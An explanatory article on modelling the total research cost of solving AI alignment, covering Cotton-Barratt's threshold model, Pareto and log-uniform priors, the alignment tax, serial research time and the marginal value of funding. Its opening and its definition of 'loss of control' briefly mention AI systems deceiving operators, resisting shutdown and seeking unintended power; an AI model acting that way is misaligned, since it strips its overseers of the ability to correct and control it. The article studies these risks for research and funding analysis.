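# Probability distributions over the total research cost of solving AI alignment

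## What the total research cost of alignment means

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Researchers worry that a highly capable system might deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gather power nobody meant it to have. They have partial methods for steering today's systems, but disagree widely about how much more work it would take to steer systems far more capable than people.

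The total research cost of alignment, D, is the cumulative resources, past and future, that research would need to solve the problem. Some writers call it the problem's difficulty. Nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten, so a single estimate conveys little. A probability distribution over D shows how plausible an analyst finds each possible cost. The analyst can use it to work out the chance that a given budget is enough.

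### The threshold model

Cotton-Barratt proposed the definition in a 2014 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. His examples of problems with unknown difficulty included fusion power and writing down a concrete description of human values. He treated each problem as wholly unsolved until people have spent D on it, and wholly solved after that.

If everyone knew that D was $50 billion, a chart of success against spending would be a single step, at zero up to $50 billion and at 100% beyond it. Someone who gave equal odds to $50 billion and $500 billion would draw two steps, one up to 50% and another up to 100%. With more possible values the steps shrink and the chart becomes a smooth curve. In symbols, the chance of success with a budget z is

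P(D ≤ z) = F(z),

where F is the cumulative probability. The smoothness comes entirely from the analyst's ignorance. Research in this model does not get gradually closer to a partial solution.

In this invented example, an analyst assigns the probabilities below to cost bands and spreads each probability evenly within its band on a log scale. On that scale, $1 billion to $10 billion is as wide as $10 billion to $100 billion, because both are tenfold increases.

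| Total cost D | Probability | Cumulative probability at the top of the band | Average density, in percentage points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 billion | 20% | 20% | 2.2 |
| $10–100 billion | 40% | 60% | 0.44 |
| $100 billion–1 trillion | 30% | 90% | 0.033 |
| $1–10 trillion | 10% | 100% | 0.0011 |

Density is probability per unit of cost, or how much an extra dollar at a given point adds to the chance of success. The second band is the most likely, with twice the probability of the first, but it is ten times as wide in dollars, so an extra dollar adds five times as much probability in the first band.

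The median of D is about $56 billion, so the cost is equally likely to be above or below that figure. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is about $525 billion. The top band holds a tenth of the probability but accounts for three quarters of the mean. An analyst with these beliefs could therefore truthfully report an expected cost of half a trillion dollars and an 82% chance that the cost will be lower. The mean is usually well above the median in distributions like this one, which span several factors of ten, so a quoted "average" cost of alignment means little unless its author states which average it is.

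Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the threshold is a simplification, since resources differ in quality and researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he expected these complications to have little effect on the estimates. He also warned against extrapolating from partial progress, because one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty, in which case answering the others brings the solution hardly any closer.

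### What counts as solved

Putting probabilities on D requires a definition of solving alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, bases his on avoiding "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet and people end up sidelined or dead. By his definition, developers have solved alignment once they have built superintelligent agents (systems vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task) and can safely use those agents' main beneficial abilities, without having lost control.

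Humanity could also escape failure without solving alignment. Carlsmith uses "avoiding" the problem for cases where nobody builds superintelligent agents, and "handling" it for cases where people build them but can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research. F(z) therefore differs from the probability that things go well. A world that never builds such agents can do fine without completing the research that D measures, while in another world one company might solve the problem and a less careful rival might still lose control of its own systems.

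Several stricter standards are in circulation, and Carlsmith adopts none of them:

- Safety at all scales means that developers could go on to build the most capable agents that technology will ever permit, and do it safely.
- Fully competitive safety means that they could do so while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals.
- Permanent safety rules out loss of control for all time.
- Complete alignment means that the systems fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

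If one standard includes another, the stricter one costs at least as much to meet, so its curve F lies at or below the other's at every budget. The size of the gap is unclear. Carlsmith expects safe superintelligent systems to do much of the work towards the stricter goals, which would leave little extra work for humans, but he also accepts that those systems might find no safe way to go further.

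A related question is whether alignment must be solved once or repeatedly. Leike (2022), who then led alignment research at OpenAI, contrasts the two cases in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. In the first, a fixed amount of research is enough to find a method that works for all later systems, and what matters is whether humanity can do that much research in time. In the second, every new generation of systems needs its own round of alignment work. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, makes the same distinction between once-and-done problems, such as correcting errors in noisy signals, and ongoing ones, such as computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology creates new ways to attack. Many problems mix the two, requiring one large discovery and then a smaller amount of permanent work.

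If alignment is an ongoing problem, spending never stops and D has no finite value. An analyst can make D finite by choosing a level of capability and counting only the research required up to that level. The analyst also has to choose a level of risk because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, more investment can reduce the danger without eliminating it. Two people could agree about every fact and still give medians a factor of a hundred apart if one means "safe enough for a human-level research assistant" and the other means "safe for every system ever built".

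### Which resources count

Much work on alignment doubles as product development. Training a chatbot on human ratings makes it better behaved and easier to sell, and an analyst can count all, part or none of the cost. The analyst also chooses whether D covers only the cost of discovering a solution or also the cost of applying it to each system. Cotton-Barratt combines the two when he measures safety by cumulative investment, and notes that this is untidy.

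It also matters whether the cost is measured in dollars or in person-years. A person-year is one full-time researcher's work for one year. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, $10 billion pays for 20,000 person-years, but only 10,000 if half the money is spent on computing. Estimates from past research projects are usually in person-years, and converting them to dollars requires assumptions about salaries and equipment that can change the result several-fold.

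D includes past spending, and past failure is evidence about how large D is. Suppose that in the invented example the field has already spent $10 billion without success. The analyst removes the lowest band and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8 so that they again sum to one, which gives 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The median of D rises from $56 billion to $100 billion, of which $90 billion remains to be spent. Cotton-Barratt says this step, called truncation, requires that people can recognise success when they reach it. Alignment may not meet this condition, so the field could believe it had solved the problem when it had not. Leike expects the methods that work on current models to stop working at some point, in particular once systems take on tasks whose results people struggle to evaluate.

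Finally, the problem may have no solution. Cotton-Barratt observes that some problems will turn out to be impossible, but a distribution that sums to 100% over finite costs gives that outcome zero probability. Assigning a probability to "never" fixes this. If "never" gets 20% and the other probabilities are scaled down to match, the chance of success at $100 billion falls from 60% to 48%, and it can't exceed 80% at any budget. The mean is no longer finite, while the median only rises to about $121 billion. Spending $100 billion without success would then raise the probability of "never" from 20% to 38%.

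### The alignment tax and the right budget

People often confuse D with the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI risk discussion site LessWrong, defines the tax as the extra cost of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. That cost can be money, developer time, computing or lost performance. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

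Published figures for the alignment tax are rough. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He added that most of this expense did not depend on the model's size, so the percentage would be smaller for a more expensive model. He measured lost performance separately, as the extra computing a model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. By this measure, a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%.

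Some writers think the alignment tax can be negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) cites GPT-4, which was both more useful and better aligned after training than the raw model. A commenter on the essay objected that the training had rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that rewarding helpfulness alone would probably have made the model even more capable. Settling this would require comparing GPT-4 with a system trained to be useful with no regard for safety, rather than with the raw model, which nobody would sell.

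A high safety tax may also be bearable if it applies to only a few tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 1% of tasks cost ten times as much to run, the total cost rises by 9%.

None of these figures estimates D. InstructGPT's development cost covered building a better assistant, and Leike did not present it as the cost of a general solution. D and the alignment tax can also move in opposite directions, since decades of expensive research might produce a method that is almost free to apply, while an inexpensive discovery might be far too slow in use. The two are tied together only under a standard such as fully competitive safety, where a method with a high tax does not count as a solution and D has to include the research that lowers the tax.

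D also differs from the amount society ought to spend, which depends on the value of success and on the other uses of the money. In the invented example, suppose $100 billion has already been spent without success. Another $900 billion then has a 75% chance of working, so it is worth spending for anyone who values success at more than $1.2 trillion. Someone who values success far less could accept the same distribution and stop spending. Conversely, a model of optimal spending can imply a distribution over cost.

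### Whether one number exists

All of this assumes that a dollar or a person-year contributes the same amount whenever it is spent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that much of alignment research violates this assumption. His *A note about differential technological development* (2022) gives a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years. 900 of them divide into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the 25-year pieces, even if it also delivers all 900 person-years of parallel work.

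The total of 1,000 person-years does not show the constraint. Ten thousand researchers could do that much work in about five weeks and still lack the four slow pieces. Soares classes the study of an existing AI system's behaviour and inner workings as parallel work, since a large workforce can observe many things at once. He classes theory as serial work, because progress depends on someone first finding the right concepts.

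Adding researchers may also fail to produce a solution sooner because each brings a different vision of it. Suppose every vision takes 30 years to mature and has an independent 10% chance of working. Ten teams with ten visions have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, up from 10% for a single team, but success still takes 30 years.

The opposing view is that the field mainly lacks researcher-years. Few people have worked on alignment, so slow progress so far is only weak evidence that the problem is inherently slow to solve, and it should attract more talent and money as advanced AI gets nearer. In the discussion beneath Soares's note, one commenter pointed out that his examples of serial work came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when a country assigns many more people to it, as in wartime. Someone replied that this was true of later stages, when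 the framework has been invented and an enormous number of engineers could work in parallel. On this account, the two sides disagree about how much conceptual work remains. Another commenter doubted that theory is needed at all, since practical know-how might keep current systems safe enough to help align the next ones.

Economics offers some support to each side. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams that repeat the same work produce hardly more knowledge than one, whereas two factories make twice as many goods. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and large groups have to divide their work and recombine it. Yet Trammell also thinks that a shortage of research inputs has historically limited progress more, because methods for working in parallel improved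 fast enough. He writes about research in general and says that the question has barely been studied. Soares's numbers are illustrative, so the serial share of alignment research remains a matter of judgement.

A need for serial time changes the distribution in a definite way. Success by a deadline t now requires both that the money suffices and that the slowest chain of work, of length T, finishes in time:

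P(success) = P(D ≤ z and T ≤ t).

This probability cannot exceed P(T ≤ t), however large z becomes. For anyone facing the deadline, the remaining probability has the same effect as the probability assigned to "never". Spending faster may also raise D, since a crowded field duplicates more work, in which case D depends on the pace of spending. An analyst can still treat D as one number if the estimate specifies a deadline or a rate of spending.

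The distribution can help funders decide how much to spend, because the slope of F shows how much another billion dollars would raise the chance that the budget is enough. It can also help governments and companies decide whether to seek more time instead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies partly by how much time they would free for safety work. That time is about ten years under strong international cooperation, and two to nine months if a leading company uses only its own head start. Suppose, in the invented example, that the serial work has a 40% chance of missing the deadline, independently of its cost. A budget of $100 billion then gives a 36% chance of success. Raising the budget tenfold increases that to 54%, while keeping it at $100 billion and removing the deadline increases it to 60%.

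## Pareto and log-uniform priors for problems of unknown difficulty

The probabilities in the invented example were arbitrary. In his 2014 article, Cotton-Barratt looked for a way to choose such probabilities when the analyst knows very little about D. He had in mind problems, such as settling a research question or winning a political change, that people need to solve only once and that don't resemble tasks of known difficulty. Proofreading a 100,000-word book is not such a problem, because the analyst can estimate how long the rest will take from the first few pages.

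### Total ignorance and the Pareto distribution

Suppose people have spent an amount z on a problem without solving it, and the analyst knows nothing else. The analyst has no other sum to compare z with, so the chance that the total cost exceeds three times z should be the same whether z is $1 million or $1 billion.

Let g(t) be the chance that D exceeds t times the sum already spent. To exceed 6z, the cost must exceed 2z and then, once people have spent 2z in vain, exceed three times that amount. So g(6) = g(2) × g(3), and in general

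g(s × t) = g(s) × g(t).

The only decreasing functions that satisfy this are powers of t, which gives

P(D > tz, given D > z) = t^(−α), for any t of 1 or more.

This is the Pareto distribution. Its positive shape parameter α controls the thickness of the tail, and a lower α puts more probability on very high costs.

Cotton-Barratt argues that someone with no information about the scale of the difficulty should hold a scale-free prior, one that keeps its shape when every cost is multiplied by the same factor. Such a prior must follow a power law, and truncating it at z leaves a Pareto distribution. He credits the model to Fallenstein and Mennen (2013). *Predicting AGI* justifies it by dimensional analysis (essentially the argument above about having only one sum for comparison), by a link to stable distributions, and by Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken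 run will end.

MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, explains that they were forecasting when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains, rather than a cost or the arrival of AGI itself. They compare that moment to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway. They conclude that a Pareto distribution should shift attention towards short-term strategies, compared with a less skewed distribution with the same median, because a Pareto distribution is densest at its start.

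Ignorance doesn't determine α. The table assumes $10 billion of unsuccessful spending and shows how much depends on the choice.

| α | Median total cost | Chance of success by $100 billion | Mean total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $14 billion | 99% | $20 billion |
| 1 | $20 billion | 90% | infinite |
| 0.5 | $40 billion | 68% | infinite |
| 0.2 | $320 billion | 37% | infinite |

The best-known argument for a particular value of α gives α = 1. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) discusses this argument as it applies to lifespans, where the "Lindy effect" is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. The astrophysicist Richard Gott starts with a prior that gives every order of magnitude the same probability, so the density at t is proportional to 1/t. Observing that something has reached age t₀ rules out all shorter lifespans, but this doesn't produce a usable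 distribution because the area under 1/t beyond any point is infinite. Gott therefore multiplies the density by another 1/t, because the longer a thing lasts in total, the less likely an observer is to come across it at exactly its present age. The result is proportional to 1/t², a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

For research costs, Gott's extra step treats the latest dollar spent as a random draw from all the dollars people will spend before solving the problem. This is hard to defend for alignment. People ask what alignment will cost partly because they expect spending to grow, so they are probably asking early. The step also produces oddly narrow estimates. If a field has spent $1 billion, Gott's method gives a 95% chance that the total will be between $1.03 billion and $40 billion.

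Gott's forecasts have done well, but that is little evidence for the Pareto shape. He made 95% intervals for the 44 Broadway plays running on a certain day, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their intervals. Ord shows that a related rule, guessing that the remaining lifespan equals the present age, is too high and too low equally often over a whole population, whatever the true distribution. This holds even for human lifespans, which don't follow a Pareto distribution.

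Mathematics offers a more direct check. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examined 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The waiting times roughly fitted an exponential distribution, in which a conjecture has about a 1% chance of resolution each year, however old it is. Distributions with a power-law tail fitted slightly worse, but there were too few cases to rule them out. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, also found an exponential pattern, with a half-life of 117 years. If research costs followed this pattern at a known rate, the median remaining cost would stay the same however much money had been spent without success, whereas under a Pareto distribution it would rise in proportion to the money spent.

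This exponential pattern is measured in years, however, not effort. If the work on each conjecture grew by 2% a year, a Pareto distribution over total work would look roughly exponential in years over long periods, and an annual rate of 1% would correspond to an α of about 0.5. But Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures also grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of world population. The work on each one may therefore not have grown at all, in which case the exponential pattern would hold for effort too. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

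Cotton-Barratt hoped to estimate α from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. An earlier forecast in *New Scientist* had relied on 18 solved mathematical problems, and a reader objected that it ignored the unsolved ones. An α estimated only from solved problems would have the same flaw, because the sample would leave out the hardest problems and make the tail look too thin.

### A wide curve approximated by a box

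Most people know more than the Pareto model assumes. They may have a rough idea of what comparable projects cost, or be confident that no solution is imminent. Cotton-Barratt therefore turned to a weaker assumption, that the analyst doesn't know the order of magnitude of D. He made this precise with the rule of thumb that, for any cost X, the probability that D lies between X and 10X is at most 30%. Analysts can raise or lower the 30% depending on how unsure they are. The rule applies to beliefs held before work on the problem starts, since later failures will change them.

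He expects the curve to be fairly smooth on a log scale, because an analyst this unsure has no reason to think one cost much more likely than similar costs. It will probably have a single peak, unless the analyst has several distinct ideas of how alignment might be solved. The 30% rule keeps the peak low and the curve wide.

Drawing the exact curve takes a lot of work, and few people would trust the details. Cotton-Barratt replaces it with a flat-topped box that runs from x, the lowest plausible cost, to y, the highest. This is the log-uniform distribution. The width of the box on a natural-log scale is w = ln(y/x), and its height must be 1/w for the total probability to be one. The chance of success with a budget z is the share of the box to the left of z:

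P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

The slope of this curve is the chance that an extra unit of money at z brings success:

marginal chance at z = 1 / (z × ln(y/x)).

After z of unsuccessful spending, truncation changes this to

marginal chance after z has failed = 1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

The Pareto counterpart is α/z. In both models an extra dollar is worth less as spending grows, mainly because of the factor 1/z. The box model has 1/ln(y/z) in place of α, so an analyst can translate between the two. An α of 1 is equivalent, at that level of spending, to believing that the highest plausible cost is only 2.7 times what people have already spent. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the width of a box is easier to judge than α.

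In the box model, every doubling of total resources adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from z to 2z increases the numerator ln(z/x) by ln 2, whatever z is, so the chance rises by ln 2 / ln(y/x). Each doubling requires twice the resources of the one before, but is equally valuable if success is worth the same whenever it comes. A later article in the series uses these chances to work out the value of extra work.

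### An example from $1 billion to $1 trillion

Let x be $1 billion and y be $1 trillion. The box then covers three orders of magnitude, each with a third of the probability. (This slightly breaks the 30% rule, which would require y to be at least about 2,150 times x.) The chance of success by $10 billion is

ln(10) / ln(1,000) = 1/3.

Each doubling of total spending adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion therefore adds as much as going from $500 billion to $1 trillion, and costs one five-hundredth as much.

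If an analyst instead spread the probability evenly over dollars from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the first $10 billion would have less than a 1% chance of being enough, because it covers only a tiny part of that range. This prior puts 90% of the probability above $100 billion, which is a strong assumption about the order of magnitude, even though the prior may look neutral.

The median of the log-uniform distribution is the square root of x times y, about $32 billion. The mean is (y − x) / ln(y/x), about $145 billion. Costs above $100 billion account for 90% of the mean, although they have only a third of the probability.

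If the field spends $10 billion without success, the median rises to $100 billion and the mean to $215 billion. The next $1 billion then has about a 2.1% chance of bringing success, up from the 1.4% the analyst gave that same billion before any work began. The chance rises because the failure eliminates one third of the original probability, and the remainder is rescaled to sum to one. The outlook is still worse overall, because the field has spent $10 billion and ruled out the cheapest possibilities.

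As failures accumulate, the chance of success from each further billion falls until spending reaches about $368 billion (y/e). It then rises, because the model assumes a solution will come before the $1 trillion ceiling, and by $900 billion it is higher than it was at $100 billion. An analyst who had seen $900 billion spent without success would have better reason to doubt the ceiling than to grow more optimistic.

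Raising y to $100 trillion widens the box to five orders of magnitude. The chance of success by $10 billion falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and the median rises tenfold to about $316 billion. The mean rises sixtyfold, to about $8.7 trillion. If the two analysts quoted only average costs, they would appear to disagree greatly, even though they disagree only moderately about what $10 billion can do.

### Other shapes over the same range

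A log-uniform prior drops abruptly to zero at its bounds, which is implausible. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on the log scale, falls off smoothly instead. The table compares the other shapes with a lognormal that has 90% of its mass between $1 billion and $1 trillion.

| Prior | Chance by $10 billion | Chance by $100 billion | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in dollars, $1 billion–1 trillion | 0.9% | 9.9% | $501 billion | $501 billion |
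| Log-uniform, $1 billion–1 trillion | 33% | 67% | $32 billion | $145 billion |
| Lognormal, 90% in $1 billion–1 trillion | 29% | 71% | $32 billion | $287 billion |
| Pareto from $1 billion, α = 0.2 | 37% | 60% | $32 billion | infinite |
| Log-uniform, $1 billion–100 trillion | 20% | 40% | $316 billion | $8.7 trillion |

The log-uniform, lognormal and Pareto curves with a median of $32 billion give similar probabilities that $10 billion or $100 billion is enough. Their means range from $145 billion to infinity. In the lognormal case, the 5% of outcomes above $1 trillion account for about two thirds of the mean. Ord warns that when α is 1 or less, the mean depends entirely on tail values far beyond anything people have observed, and that some unforeseen limit may cut those values off. The median is much less sensitive to such a limit. A funder can therefore choose between budgets without settling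 the exact shape of the distribution, as long as the decision doesn't depend on the mean cost.

Cotton-Barratt says the box in his illustration is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. This also holds for the lognormal in the table, whose height on the log scale is within a factor of two of the box's from about $1.7 billion to $585 billion and falls to a third of the box's at the edges. But the lognormal is more peaked than his 30% rule allows, with 42% of its probability in the central factor of ten. A lognormal that met the rule would need a 90% range spanning a factor of about 19,000.

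A lognormal is a natural choice when the cost is a product of several uncertain factors. An analyst might multiply the number of subproblems by the person-years each one takes, the cost of a person-year and an allowance for computing. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the distribution of a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve if none of them dominates. The product is often less uncertain than people expect. If four independent lognormal factors each have a 90% range spanning a factor of ten, their product has a 90% range spanning a factor of 100, because high values of some offset low values of others. If the four factors always rose and fell together, the range would span a factor of 10,000. Nine such independent factors would be needed to span the factor of 1,000 in the table.

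Treating the total cost as a sum over many subproblems suggests a narrower distribution. Suppose alignment consists of 100 independent subproblems, each with a log-uniform cost between $10 million and $10 billion. The mean total is again $145 billion, but the total has a 90% chance of lying between roughly $109 billion and $183 billion. That range spans less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 1,000 for each subproblem.

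That calculation depends on the subproblems being independent. If they all depend on whether the same approach works, the amounts of work they require will tend to rise and fall together, and adding them up removes little of the uncertainty. The analyst also has to know how many subproblems there are, because a single one could require more work than all the others combined, as Cotton-Barratt's warning about partial progress implies. A detailed list of research tasks can therefore lead an analyst to a distribution that is far too narrow, even if the estimate for each task is suitably wide.

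### Reasons for using a log scale

The main theoretical reason to use a log-uniform prior is scale invariance. Changing from dollars to euros or to thousands of dollars shouldn't affect anyone's beliefs, and a prior that is flat on a log scale stays flat after the change, provided the endpoints move with it. A prior that is flat in dollars also stays flat after a change of units, but it conflicts with a flat prior over the number of equally costly problems that $1 trillion would pay for, which could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Spreading the probability evenly over that number gives a 90% chance that D is at most $10 billion, while spreading it evenly over dollars gives less than 1%. The log-uniform prior gives one third whether it is applied to the cost or to the number of problems.

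This argument is weaker once the analyst knows something relevant. Ord makes the same point about Gott's result, which he calls "highly dependent on knowing exactly nothing". People know something about alignment, such as what researchers earn and how large other research programmes have been. These facts give the problem a scale and may justify a hump in the distribution.

Cotton-Barratt also mentions Benford's law, which holds roughly for distributions of this kind. It says that in many real-world data sets, about 30% of numbers begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with the digit 9. A log-uniform distribution over whole orders of magnitude follows the law exactly, whereas a uniform distribution over the same range would give each digit about 11%. But the law concerns only the leading digit, and a wide lognormal satisfies it almost as well. It therefore supports using a distribution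 that is smooth on a log scale, but doesn't help in choosing between a log-uniform and a lognormal.

The log-uniform prior is also convenient because it needs only two numbers, and anyone with a calculator can work out the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt describes his models as "quite crude but easy to work with". He meant them to encourage rough estimates and to give people something to improve on.

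Whole fields of research provide some empirical support. In a companion article of 2015, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems. Cotton-Barratt's essay on the theory behind the law assumes that difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to benefits. Each tenfold range of difficulty then holds a similar number of problems but takes about ten times the resources to solve as the range below, so every doubling of resources yields roughly the same benefit. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that major discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. The number of new drugs approved in the United States follows a similar pattern, although other causes may contribute.

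If difficulties are spread out like this, and nothing distinguishes a given problem from others in its field, then a log-uniform prior is a reasonable description of its cost. This idea has influenced grantmaking. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, treats the returns to its grants as logarithmic by default and cites Cotton-Barratt's model. For the charity evaluator GiveWell, it assumed that returns diminish more slowly, so that doubling the spending lowers the value of an extra dollar by 23% instead of halving it, as logarithmic returns would.

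The evidence is weaker for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. If the chance of solving alignment rose with the square root of spending between $1 billion and $1 trillion, $10 billion would have only a 7% chance of being enough, and the median cost would be about $266 billion. Counting contributors is a rough way to measure progress, and a pattern across many problems may not hold for a single problem. Even so, because alignment is a young field, the square-root pattern is a reason to doubt that early money is as valuable as the log-uniform prior implies.

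### Objections and replies

Taken literally, a prior that gives every order of magnitude the same probability is not a probability distribution. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude, so the total is infinite if that probability is positive and zero if it is zero. Ord notes that such a prior need not be a problem if later evidence turns it into a proper distribution. Gott's two steps do that, but unsuccessful spending alone does not, because it rules out only low costs. Cotton-Barratt avoids the problem by limiting the range to plausible costs.

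The analyst must then choose endpoints, and there is no obviously correct choice. If y is $1 trillion, lowering x from $1 billion to $100 million raises the chance of success by $10 billion from one third to one half. Once people have spent more than x without success, x drops out of the formula, but y never does. After $10 billion of failure, the chance of success by $100 billion is 50% if y is $1 trillion and 25% if y is $100 trillion. This hundredfold increase in y only halves the probability because y enters the formula through its logarithm, but the mean grows almost in proportion to y.

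Known minimum and maximum costs also change the shape of the distribution. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable one. Suppose that solving alignment requires $20 billion of routine testing in addition to research with the log-uniform cost from the example. The total cost is then at least $21 billion, and a third of the probability is concentrated between $21 billion and $30 billion, a narrow range on the log scale.

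A ceiling arises when people know a slow but certain method and are looking for a faster one. If such a method cost $200 billion, nobody would need to spend more. The 23% of the probability above that figure would move to exactly $200 billion, and the mean would fall from $145 billion to about $75 billion. Cotton-Barratt replies that cases like these depart from the assumption of great ignorance. The analyst can apply the log-uniform prior to the unknown part and then add the known part. The floor seems more relevant to alignment, because nobody has a slow method that is certain to work.

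Another objection is that log-scale priors exaggerate the chance of success in the near future. Under a Pareto distribution, the next dollar always has some chance of solving the problem, and a better chance than any later dollar. Yet people can often see that a solution is not close. Cotton-Barratt accepts this, giving the example that an extra $100 spent on fusion power today will certainly not deliver it today. He replies that decisions should depend on the difference extra money makes compared with what would have happened otherwise, and that the stretch where success is clearly out of reach has much less effect on this comparison.

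The objection may make little difference to the estimates. Suppose that after $10 billion has been spent without success, the analyst is sure that the next $5 billion won't be enough either. Moving the truncation point up to $15 billion lowers the chance of success before total spending reaches $100 billion from 50% to 45%. The objection matters more to someone deciding on a budget of a few billion dollars, since the adjustment removes any chance of success below $15 billion. Fallenstein and Mennen's choice of milestone avoids part of the difficulty, because researchers may be sure that they won't solve a problem this year and still be unable to rule out an insight that shows them how much work remains.

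Finally, the problem may be impossible to solve, but the log-uniform and Pareto distributions both give this zero probability. The fix is again to give "never" its own probability. If that probability is 20% and the range still ends at $1 trillion, the chance of solving the problem for $10 billion or less falls from 33% to 27%.

Failure then makes impossibility more likely. If the problem is solvable, the first $10 billion has a two-thirds chance of falling short. If it is impossible, the money is certain to fall short. The updated probability of impossibility is

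0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3) ≈ 27%.

The probability that the problem has no solution reaches 43% after $100 billion of research has failed. It reaches 100% after $1 trillion, the highest cost the model allows for a solution. If that ceiling were $100 trillion, $1 trillion of failed research would raise the probability only to 38%.

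## Eliciting a distribution from one probability and one multiple

To use a log-uniform prior, an analyst has to name the highest plausible cost, and few people could do that confidently for alignment. Cotton-Barratt's shortcut is easier. The analyst instead picks a multiple of the effort so far and estimates the chance that people will have solved the problem by the time total effort reaches that multiple.

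Let z be the resources spent so far, y a larger total, and p the probability that alignment is solved by the time total spending reaches y. The analyst needs to estimate only p and the ratio y/z, not z itself. For example, an analyst who thinks there is an even chance of success by the time the field has used 100 times the resources it has used so far would answer p = 0.5 and y/z = 100.

If the prior is log-uniform between z and y, this answer also gives the chance of success at any total x in between:

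P(D ≤ x) = p × ln(x/z) / ln(y/z).

In the example, each tenfold increase in total effort adds 25 percentage points to the probability, and each doubling adds 7.5. The answer doesn't determine how the remaining 50% is divided between costs above y and "never".

A second question can test the assumption. Someone who gives a 50% chance of success at 100 times past effort should give about 25% at ten times. If they say 5%, they think an easy solution is unlikely, and the formula overstates the value of early work. Cotton-Barratt allows for this with an extra factor that lowers the estimate when success is not yet plausible. He also suggests choosing a multiple for which p is between about 0.2 and 0.8. Near 0 or 1, the estimate would depend on the ends of the distribution, where assuming a flat distribution is least realistic.

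### The value of one more unit of work

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses p and y/z to calculate the value of an extra unit of research. If a funder doesn't support a piece of research today, somebody will usually do it later, so extra work mostly brings the solution forward. Its value is the benefit of having the solution sooner. Crediting an extra dollar with all the future benefits of a solution would greatly overstate the dollar's value.

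Suppose other people spend R dollars a year on the problem. One more dollar lets the field reach the required total 1/R years earlier, so if a solution is worth B a year, the gain is B/R. With $5 billion of research a year, an extra $1 billion brings the solution forward by a fifth of a year, or 73 days. If annual spending has grown to $50 billion by the time the solution arrives, the same $1 billion brings it forward by about a week.

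The analyst doesn't know when the solution will arrive, so the next step is to average the gain over all possible years. Cotton-Barratt assumes that annual spending grows at a constant rate f and has done so in the past, which means that total spending grows at the same rate. For small f, it takes about ln(y/z)/f years to get from z to y. Under the log-uniform prior, every one of those years has the same chance of bringing success:

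annual chance = p × f / ln(y/z).

If success comes n years from now, the gain from a unit spent today is B/R divided by (1 + f)ⁿ, because annual spending will have grown by that factor. Adding up these gains over a long period gives about B/(R × f). Multiplying this by the annual chance cancels f:

value of one more unit ≈ p × B / (R × ln(y/z)).

The growth rate cancels out because it has two opposite effects. Faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also makes an extra dollar a smaller share of the budget in the year of success.

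The sum should stop when spending reaches y, which multiplies the result by 1 − z/y. This lowers the value by 1% if y is 100 times z and by half if y is twice z. The correction matters most for problems that seem nearly solved. As y approaches z, the simple formula gives ever larger values, while the corrected one approaches p × B/R.

Cotton-Barratt points out that the formula resembles an informal method that GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to compare causes. They asked how large a problem was (measured by B in the formula), how neglected it was (1/R) and how easy progress would be (p/ln(y/z)). He had not set out to reproduce their method, and he took the resemblance as some evidence for it.

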